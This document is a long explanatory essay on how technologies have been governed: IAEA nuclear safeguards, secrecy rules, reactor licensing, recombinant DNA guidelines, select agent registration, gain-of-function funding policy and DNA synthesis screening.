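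The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%. For natural uranium, it is 10 tons. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Critics consider the plutonium figure too high, since the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg.

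The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium was still in used reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore have to check separated plutonium more often than used fuel.

The basic method is bookkeeping. Over a given period, a plant's "material unaccounted for" is

*MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*.

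If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends with 109 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for. Fuel at a power reactor comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, so the unaccounted-for amount should be zero. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, so its staff must measure liquids and powders, some of which stick to the pipes. The unaccounted-for amount there is almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything.

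The IAEA's benchmark for measurement error at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1%, expressed as one standard deviation. For a plant that handles 5,000 kg a year, that is 50 kg, or more than six significant quantities. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can't raise the alarm until about 82 kg appears to be missing (1.645 × 50). A thief would have to take about 165 kg, enough for 20 bombs, before the chance of an alarm reached 95%.

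Balancing the books more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. With monthly balances, the plant handles about 417 kg each time and the error falls to about 4.2 kg. The alarm level falls to 6.9 kg, and inspectors have a 61% chance of noticing if 8 kg disappears in a single month. They must also expect a false alarm about every 20 months. Monthly balances help much less against slow theft. Somebody who takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month has 8 kg after a year, but each month's loss is too small to stand out from the error. Adding up the monthly balances doesn't solve this if a badly calibrated instrument is off by the same amount every time.

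These difficulties have arisen in practice. In 2003, Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, out of roughly 6,900 kg. After further study, Japan attributed most of the gap to causes such as plutonium left in waste, and reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. The IAEA found no sign of diversion, but 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

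To compensate, inspectors monitor the movement of material as well as measuring its mass. They put tamper-evident seals on containers and use cameras to record what happens between visits. They check the building against its declared design, looking for undeclared pipes or exits. They also take their own samples, test the operator's instruments and wipe surfaces for particles that could reveal undeclared work. A thief might take 8 kg without the loss standing out from measurement error, but would still have to get it past the cameras and out of the building.

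Inspections don't help if the material is somewhere inspectors don't go. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s, partly on the same site as reactors that the IAEA was inspecting, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

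Inspectors also depend on the host country letting them in. In 1992, their samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea then refused further inspections, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities.

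### Controlling what people know

Congress tried to control nuclear information as tightly as the material. The 1954 Act defines "restricted data" as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it falls under the law as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if they have never seen a government document. Under the 1946 Act, passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

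The main test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked publication, an extremely rare step in American law. He feared that wrongly allowing publication could help bring about nuclear war, which no later ruling could undo.

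The order lasted six months. Researchers helping the magazine found reports with similar information on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos, where officials had declassified them by mistake. A computer programmer, Charles Hansen, then described his own version of the secret in a letter, which a Wisconsin newspaper printed in September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

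If plutonium is stolen, an inventory can reveal the loss and the police can try to recover it. Morland took no material, so there was no loss to detect or reverse. To keep the workings of the hydrogen bomb secret, the government had to stop everyone who might reach the same conclusion from publishing it, and the effort failed once a single newspaper did. Publication seems to have done little damage, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and that still requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

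In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a company in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to make material for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These countries saved years of trial and error by having detailed engineering plans, but they still had to obtain special metals and precision parts. Western governments exposed the network in 2003 by intercepting a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya.

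### Ten nuclear states

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Vermeer points out that only ten countries have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could have. They are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union collapsed, but gave them up.

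Inspections and export controls don't explain the whole difference. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, while arguing for a treaty to limit nuclear tests. Many countries that could have built a bomb were allied with the United States, which promised to defend them. American pressure also helped stop programs in South Korea and Taiwan. Still, the controls made a secret program slower, more expensive and more likely to be discovered, which gave American pressure time to work.

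Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for spreading civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, even though it produced much of today's system of controls. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules.

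Nuclear controls had a physical advantage because a power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. Suppliers can therefore offer the reactor and withhold the technology for making either material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has no such dividing line. Even for nuclear technology, the line is less clear at the enrichment plant, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

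### What reactor licensing costs

The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. To get a permit to build, a company needed only to give "reasonable assurance" that the finished plant would be safe. After building the plant, it applied for permission to operate it. Walker and Wellock explain that the AEC had little choice, because there were several competing designs and very little experience with any of them. It had to judge each plant individually, and it didn't want to hold up construction until it had resolved every question.

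This allowed a quick start, but it moved the most important decision to the point where delay was most expensive. For a hypothetical plant costing $8 billion and financed with loans at 8% interest, a year's delay before construction, when the company has spent $300 million, adds $24 million in interest, while a year's delay after the plant is complete adds $640 million.

A Long Island utility had largely finished its Shoreham nuclear plant by the mid-1980s, but local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1989, after spending more than $5 billion, the utility agreed to close the plant, which never supplied electricity commercially. That same year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined license that settles most questions before construction begins.

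Early review can also be expensive. NuScale, an Oregon company, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for the NRC to certify a small reactor design, and the technical review took about three and a half years. That expense could keep many smaller firms from applying. The NRC approved the design, but the estimated cost of the first planned plant rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the customers canceled it in 2023.

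Licensing's contribution to the price of a finished reactor is harder to establish. In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined five decades of American reactor construction costs and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Soft costs and regulatory costs overlap, because a new rule can force engineers to redesign a half-built plant, and their extra hours then count as a soft cost.

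The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received a combined license in 2012, when they were expected to cost about $14 billion. They cost more than $30 billion and started about seven years late, after problems with unfinished designs, faulty work and the bankruptcy of the main contractor. Faster licensing would not have prevented most of the overrun and delay. It could matter more for small reactors, if companies can spread the cost of one review over many identical units.

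### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations. The order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also required the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. A companion order created a way for some test reactors to operate with approval from the Department of Energy instead of an NRC license.

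The NRC had nine months to propose the new rules and until November 2026 to complete them. It treated the work as urgent, and a notice on its page *Categories of special nuclear material* listed activities under the order among those that would continue during a lapse in government funding. Reviews had also become faster. In December 2025, the NRC's staff finished the safety review for a reactor that TerraPower plans in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, compared with the 27 months originally scheduled. In mid-July 2026, the general license for small quantities of uranium and thorium and the exemption for smoke detectors were still in force with the same limits.

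Supporters see the deadlines as a remedy for an agency that gets the blame for accidents but not for useful plants that never get built. Critics fear a return to the AEC's conflict of interest, especially since Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025. A deadline saves money without reducing safety if it removes idle time or repeated paperwork. But if the staff need more time than the deadline allows to understand an unfamiliar design, they must either refuse the application or approve a reactor they haven't fully assessed.

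## Recombinant DNA

Biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s didn't know whether their work could hurt anyone, whereas the officials who first licensed nuclear energy knew how much harm a bomb could do.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that someone has joined from different sources. A researcher typically cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, inserts a gene from another organism and returns the loop to a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* puts the added DNA at less than one part in a thousand. But the usual host was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

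### A pause and a conference

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other inserted DNA from animal viruses, which might spread cancer. The scientists admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

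Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that a conference was due within months.

About 150 people from 15 countries attended that conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments should resume, with barriers matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended starting with high safety standards and changing them as evidence came in. But it advised against cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and against growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

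The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that banned some experiments and assigned every other type a level of physical containment. The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
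| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves |

The guidelines also required biological containment, meaning hosts that would struggle to survive an escape. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, scientists crippled K-12 further, so it needed nutrients rare in nature and died in sunlight or bile. No more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

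A milliliter of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a one-milliliter spill would leave at most ten carrying the DNA (10⁹ × 10⁻⁸). A 10-liter spill would leave up to 100,000, which helps explain the limit on volume.

Physical containment (P) and biological containment (EK) could partly replace each other. Cloning DNA from humans or other primates required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, but no EK3 host was available. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene therefore flew to a British military laboratory with P4 facilities, but the team accidentally cloned a rat gene instead. Its rival Genentech, a private company, built the insulin gene from chemicals, which required much less containment, and succeeded first.

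### Who had to comply

The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon extended them to their own grants. A committee at each university oversaw the work, and the main penalty was loss of funding. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), some would have licensed researchers and laboratories. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and NIH instead invited companies to comply with its guidelines voluntarily. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees, and several had sought approval to produce insulin and other proteins on a large scale. Patricia King, a lawyer on NIH's advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds," because NIH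 seemed to endorse projects it had no power to stop.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the system in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). It knew of three violations, none of which had threatened health. The low number could have meant either that scientists followed the rules or that violations went undetected, so the office drew no firm conclusion from it. A journalist who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 reported that among young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

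Some cities made the rules law. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed.

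Cambridge later required permits from companies too, and it still became one of the world's largest biotechnology centers. Harvard and MIT were surely the main attraction, but a settled local rule may have reassured investors who feared a sudden ban.

### Testing the danger

In June 1977, experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested a bad case directly. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice in tiny doses and can cause tumors in newborn rodents. In a P4 laboratory, their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.

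None of the mice that received live bacteria became infected. The viral DNA did infect mice when the researchers cut it back out of the plasmid and injected it, so the inserted genes had been intact. Purified DNA containing two copies of the viral genome joined end to end was also infectious when injected, though far less so than the virus itself. Critics cited this last result as evidence of a new route for infection. The findings were reassuring about the accident people had feared most, in which a researcher swallows the bacteria.

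The results appeared in 1979, five years after the Berg letter had called for such research. A lawsuit to block the experiment, which a court rejected in March 1978, caused part of the delay. The rules were also slow to change. Fredrickson, who was NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months. He concedes that the agency had included no procedure for revising them, and they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

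The December 1978 revision lowered containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous. It also let anyone propose a change, which the advisory committee would discuss in public after at least 30 days' notice. From then on, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980, it stopped requiring most researchers who used K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, to register their experiments with the agency. In July 1981, it exempted work in K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines almost entirely. By the mid-1980s, nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*.

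David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to go further and make the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 was still exempt from the guidelines in January 2026. The exemption did not cover DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, which also fall under separate rules.

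The biologist Alexander Rich estimated in 1985 that scientists had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without so much as "a sniffle." If 100,000 independent experiments produce no illness, the chance of illness per experiment is probably below about 3 in 100,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This is good evidence about the risk from K-12, the E. coli strain most researchers had used, but much weaker evidence about the risk from toxin genes and pathogens, which few had been allowed to use.

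### Scientists judging their own work

Critics complained that molecular biologists had defined the problem, run the conference and then dominated the committee that wrote the rules. The original committee had no specialists in infectious disease, plants or workplace health. Its task was to make the research safe, so it didn't consider whether the research should happen. NIH also had a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it regulated the science it existed to promote.

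The Office of Technology Assessment replied that only a few committee members were working with recombinant DNA, and that scientists had accepted the burden of showing their experiments were safe. NIH also broadened the committee, and by September 1980 eight of its 24 members came from fields such as law, public policy and public health.

The first guidelines were too strict, although scientists acting out of self-interest should have written lax ones. Fredrickson thinks experts on infection would have seen how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Their absence therefore delayed the scientists' work but did the public no apparent harm. The complaint about scope is harder to answer, because a committee of safety experts had no special authority to decide whether people should alter living things.

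### Regulating the product or the technique

NIH's system broke down once companies wanted to release altered organisms outdoors. In 1983 the agency approved a field test of bacteria modified to reduce frost damage to crops. The Foundation on Economic Trends, an activist group, sued because NIH had not studied the environmental effects, and a judge halted the test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then claimed authority over the test as well. The bacteria were released in a California strawberry patch in 1987.

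By then the White House had published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology (1986), which divided regulation among agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle drugs and most food, the EPA would handle pesticides and certain microbes, and the Department of Agriculture would handle plants. In principle, regulators would judge a product by its characteristics rather than by the process used to make it.

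American practice never fully matched this principle. The FDA required full approval for every drug made with recombinant DNA, even a copy of an existing drug, because the bacteria used to make it might leave new contaminants. The Department of Agriculture reviewed engineered plants if they contained DNA from a plant pest, which many did because developers used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert genes. In 1993 the department stopped requiring individual permits for trials of six common crops and instead let developers notify it and proceed if officials didn't object.

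The European Community regulated organisms according to the technique used to alter them. Its 1990 directives covered any organism whose genes had been altered in a way that doesn't occur through mating or natural recombination. Each field trial and product needed consent. Plants that breeders had mutated with radiation or chemicals were exempt, even though those methods change DNA at random in many places.

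American approvals for field trials rose from four in 1985 to 1,194 in 2002. The European Commission's research service found that trials in Europe fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. Of the companies it surveyed, 61% had canceled projects on modified organisms, citing unclear rules and an uncertain market. Engineered varieties now account for more than 90% of American corn, soybeans and cotton. European farmers grow one engineered crop, an insect-resistant corn, mostly in Spain.

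The technique-based trigger can't explain all of this difference. European trials had increased under the same directive until about 1997. Then several governments began blocking new approvals, and supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients. Mad cow disease had also made consumers distrust official assurances about food. Still, the directive required approval for every product, however harmless, so governments could block any of them and lost little by doing so.

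The American approach had failures too. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, an engineered corn, only for animal feed and industrial use, because its insect-killing protein might cause allergies in people. Farmers and grain handlers were unable to keep it apart from other corn, and two years later it turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, though investigators found no evidence that StarLink had caused allergic reactions.

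Gene editing has strained both systems. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, can make a small change without leaving foreign DNA behind. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited crops needed the same authorization as older engineered ones. The ruling is difficult to enforce because a laboratory often can't tell an edit from a natural mutation, so inspectors have to rely on the developer's records.

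In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments agreed to relax the rules for "new genomic techniques." Plants with a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most of the rules for modified organisms, once a national authority confirms that they qualify. Their seeds will need labels, but food made from them won't. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides won't qualify for the exemption. The rules include a two-year transition, so the older law still covers edited crops in 2026.

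The United States had tried something similar in 2020, when the Department of Agriculture exempted many edits that conventional breeding could have produced. A federal court struck down the rule in December 2024, and in 2025 the department was back to using its older regulations. The two systems have therefore moved closer together, since Europe now pays more attention to the final plant while American regulators still consider how it was made.

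### The gene-edited children

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent him from passing it on. The edits didn't match the natural mutation that protects people from HIV, and the girls could pass any mistakes to their own children. A third edited child was born in 2019.

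Scientists had tried to prevent this. An international summit in 2015 had declared that such births would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Vermeer counts the case as a failure of governance, especially since other researchers knew about the project and didn't stop it. China's health and science ministries had rules against such work, but no criminal law dealt specifically with edited embryos. A court sentenced He to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021.

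The 1974 pause was a request that a small group of laboratories, most of them dependent on public grants, wait a few months. Even so, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar agreements were losing their influence over scientists by 1976, before the guidelines replaced them. By 2018, thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and one scientist with access to a fertility clinic could break the norm. The norm also had no end date, and the first person to break it could expect to become famous.

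After the births, some scientists called for a global moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but other leading researchers considered it unnecessary. In May 2025, three gene-therapy organizations proposed a ten-year ban. Later that year, American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. They can't legally begin clinical trials in the United States, because since late 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications. The bar is a clause in annual spending legislation, so it lapses unless Congress renews it.

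## Dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA

Since the early 1980s, most American biologists have been able to splice genes into laboratory bacteria without asking the government. But over the following twenty years, Congress tightened control of a short list of germs and toxins, and eventually made it a crime to hold them without permission.

In 1995, owning plague bacteria was still legal. That year Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of the bacteria by mail for about $240, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. The supplier, the nonprofit American Type Culture Collection, became suspicious when he phoned to ask why the delivery was late. Police found the unopened vials in his car. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, and he got probation.

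Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required health officials to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997, anyone who shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Laboratories could keep agents they already had without registering, as long as they didn't ship or receive any.

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacteria. In response, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act in June 2002, which required laboratories to register to possess or use dangerous pathogens, not only to transfer them.

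Lawsuits couldn't deter a mass murderer or cover the cost of an epidemic. Licensing was practical because only a few hundred laboratories wanted to work with dangerous pathogens.

But the 2002 law might not have stopped the attack that prompted it. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory who was authorized to handle the bacteria. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

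### The select agent program

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the licensing system and call the listed organisms and poisons "select agents and toxins". To register, a laboratory must name a responsible official, submit safety and security plans and admit inspectors. Its certificate specifies the agents it may hold and where it may use them. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes people such as felons and fugitives. Each transfer between laboratories needs approval in advance.

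In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations, of which 36% were academic and 17% commercial. It carried out 196 inspections. About 8,900 people had current clearance, and the program denied access to 18. Laboratories reported no thefts and 273 possible releases, none of which made anyone ill. They also reported nine losses, but eight were record-keeping errors and the laboratory recovered the other item.

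These figures are less reassuring than an inventory showing no missing plutonium would be, because bacteria, unlike plutonium, multiply. A single bacterium that divides once an hour has almost 17 million descendants after a day, so a thief would need only a trace from a vial, and taking it could leave the inventory unchanged. The program therefore relies heavily on checking people. After a 2010 executive order, officials created a stricter class called Tier 1 for the agents most open to deliberate misuse. Laboratories must assess whether staff who handle these agents are trustworthy and keep watching for warning signs.

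The rules have exemptions for less dangerous material. A researcher can hold up to a gram of the poison ricin without registering, since ricin can't multiply. Living agents have no such allowance, but officials can exclude weakened strains, according to the program's *Select Agents and Toxins List*. They have excluded a strain of anthrax that farmers use to vaccinate livestock. The rules apply again if someone restores an excluded strain's ability to cause disease.

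The rules also exempt dead samples, but laboratories can be wrong about whether a sample is dead. In 2015 the Army found that staff at its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing that radiation had killed it. Nearly 200 laboratories had received material from the affected batches. Forgotten samples also go unregistered. In 2014, workers clearing a government storeroom in Maryland found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, unregistered sites have discovered listed agents at least 100 times since 2003.

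### What registration did to research

Dias and colleagues (2010), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law, using a common hospital bacterium as a control. After the law, more scientists published and more institutions collaborated. But turnover among authors rose, which didn't happen with the control, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal grants.

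Some of that extra cost must have come from the surge of money after the attacks, which paid for new buildings and drew in people new to the field. The study can't separate this from the cost of guards, paperwork and delays. The 2010 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities."

Brucella, a group of bacteria that mainly infect livestock and wildlife, including the elk and bison around Yellowstone, is a clearer example. Scientists complained that the security rules made it nearly impossible to test vaccines on large animals. Three Brucella species were among the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC in 2024. Officials removed all three species and two other agents in January 2025, according to the program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, leaving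 63 entries. The 2002 law calls for a review of the list every two years, but this review took more than four.

### Experiments that make a pathogen worse

Registration restricts who may hold a virus much more tightly than what they may do with it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Biologists call this kind of work "gain-of-function" research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could start a pandemic.

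That December, a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the methods. In March 2012 it reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, by 12 votes to six in the case of Fouchier's paper. The American board could only advise, but the Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science* was an export of sensitive technology and needed a license. He applied under protest and got one, and both papers appeared by June.

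Supporters said the work showed which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Opponents doubted that this would help anyone prevent a pandemic and thought the danger far greater. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier (2015) replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an infection should spread beyond the first victim less than once in 33 billion years. Both sides had few relevant accidents to count, so their estimates depended on which laboratories they treated as comparable and how much they trusted each safeguard.

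The United States has since changed its policy several times, always using research funding as the lever.

| Policy | What it covered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, extended in 2014 | Seven types of experiment on 15 listed agents | Required review by funders, then by universities too |
| Pause, October 2014 | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Stopped new funding |
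| Framework, December 2017 | Work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Replaced the pause with review by the health department |
| Policy of May 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Combined the earlier systems |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by what the experiment could produce | Bans funding for the most dangerous work |

The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions. The 2017 framework relied on funding agencies to refer risky proposals to a review panel, and they referred only a handful in the first five years. The agencies that wanted to fund the research were therefore deciding whether it needed review. The unresolved question of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American grants had supported work on bat coronaviruses,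 made that arrangement much harder to defend.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a replacement.

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026). It bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, undermining a vaccine or recreating an extinct pathogen.

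Research that only might have such a result can go ahead if an independent federal panel finds that it falls outside the ban. The panel should normally decide within 90 days. Scientists and universities must certify their own proposals, and the panel can audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which they report no such risk. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover laboratories without federal money, and stopping them would require new legislation, according to the policy. Purely computational work is also outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

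Even some people who wanted tighter rules worry that the definition is too broad, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Vaccine researchers, for example, routinely adapt human viruses to infect mice, which fits one of the seven outcomes, "altering the host range". Whether that work is banned then depends on the second condition, and reviewers may disagree about how likely the harm must be. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could slow the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The ambiguity is also delaying research. NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it had written its own rules.

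### Checking orders for DNA

Locks and background checks control access to stored pathogens, but a virus can sometimes be made without a stored sample. In 2002, scientists in New York built infectious poliovirus using its published genetic sequence and DNA ordered from a company. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy on synthetic DNA from that experiment.

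Most laboratories order their genes by sending a sequence to a specialist company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Those companies are a bottleneck that a government can supervise, like the suppliers of small quantities of uranium.

A careful supplier confirms that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for the order. It also runs the sequence through software that divides it into short stretches and looks for the closest match to each in a database of known organisms. If the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen, the software flags the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that under the 2024 federal framework, a match didn't count if an unregulated organism had an identical sequence, because related species share many ordinary genes. A specialist reviews each flagged order and can ask the customer for more information,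 refuse the sale or call the FBI.

Reviewing flagged orders is the expensive part of screening. If a supplier received 50,000 orders a month and flagged 0.5% of them, it would have 250 to review. At two hours each, that would occupy about three full-time specialists. A competitor that skips the checks saves those salaries and delivers sooner.

For years, American suppliers could choose whether to screen orders. Leading companies agreed on a common standard in 2009, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Under the 2024 framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from companies that declared they were screening. Executive Order 14292 then called for the framework to be revised within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking the White House whether a new version existed.

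The new U.S. DNA screening policy came out on November 5, 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, federal grantees will have to use approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The biggest change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and try to catch lapses by suppliers, instead of accepting a company's word. New benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory, will have to block any job that approved software hasn't cleared, apart from limited offline use.

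The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work on time. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who notes that the rules don't apply to the many benchtop machines already in use and that scientists have other ways to alter DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects to the 50-nucleotide minimum and to the largest gap, that buyers without federal funding can still use any supplier.

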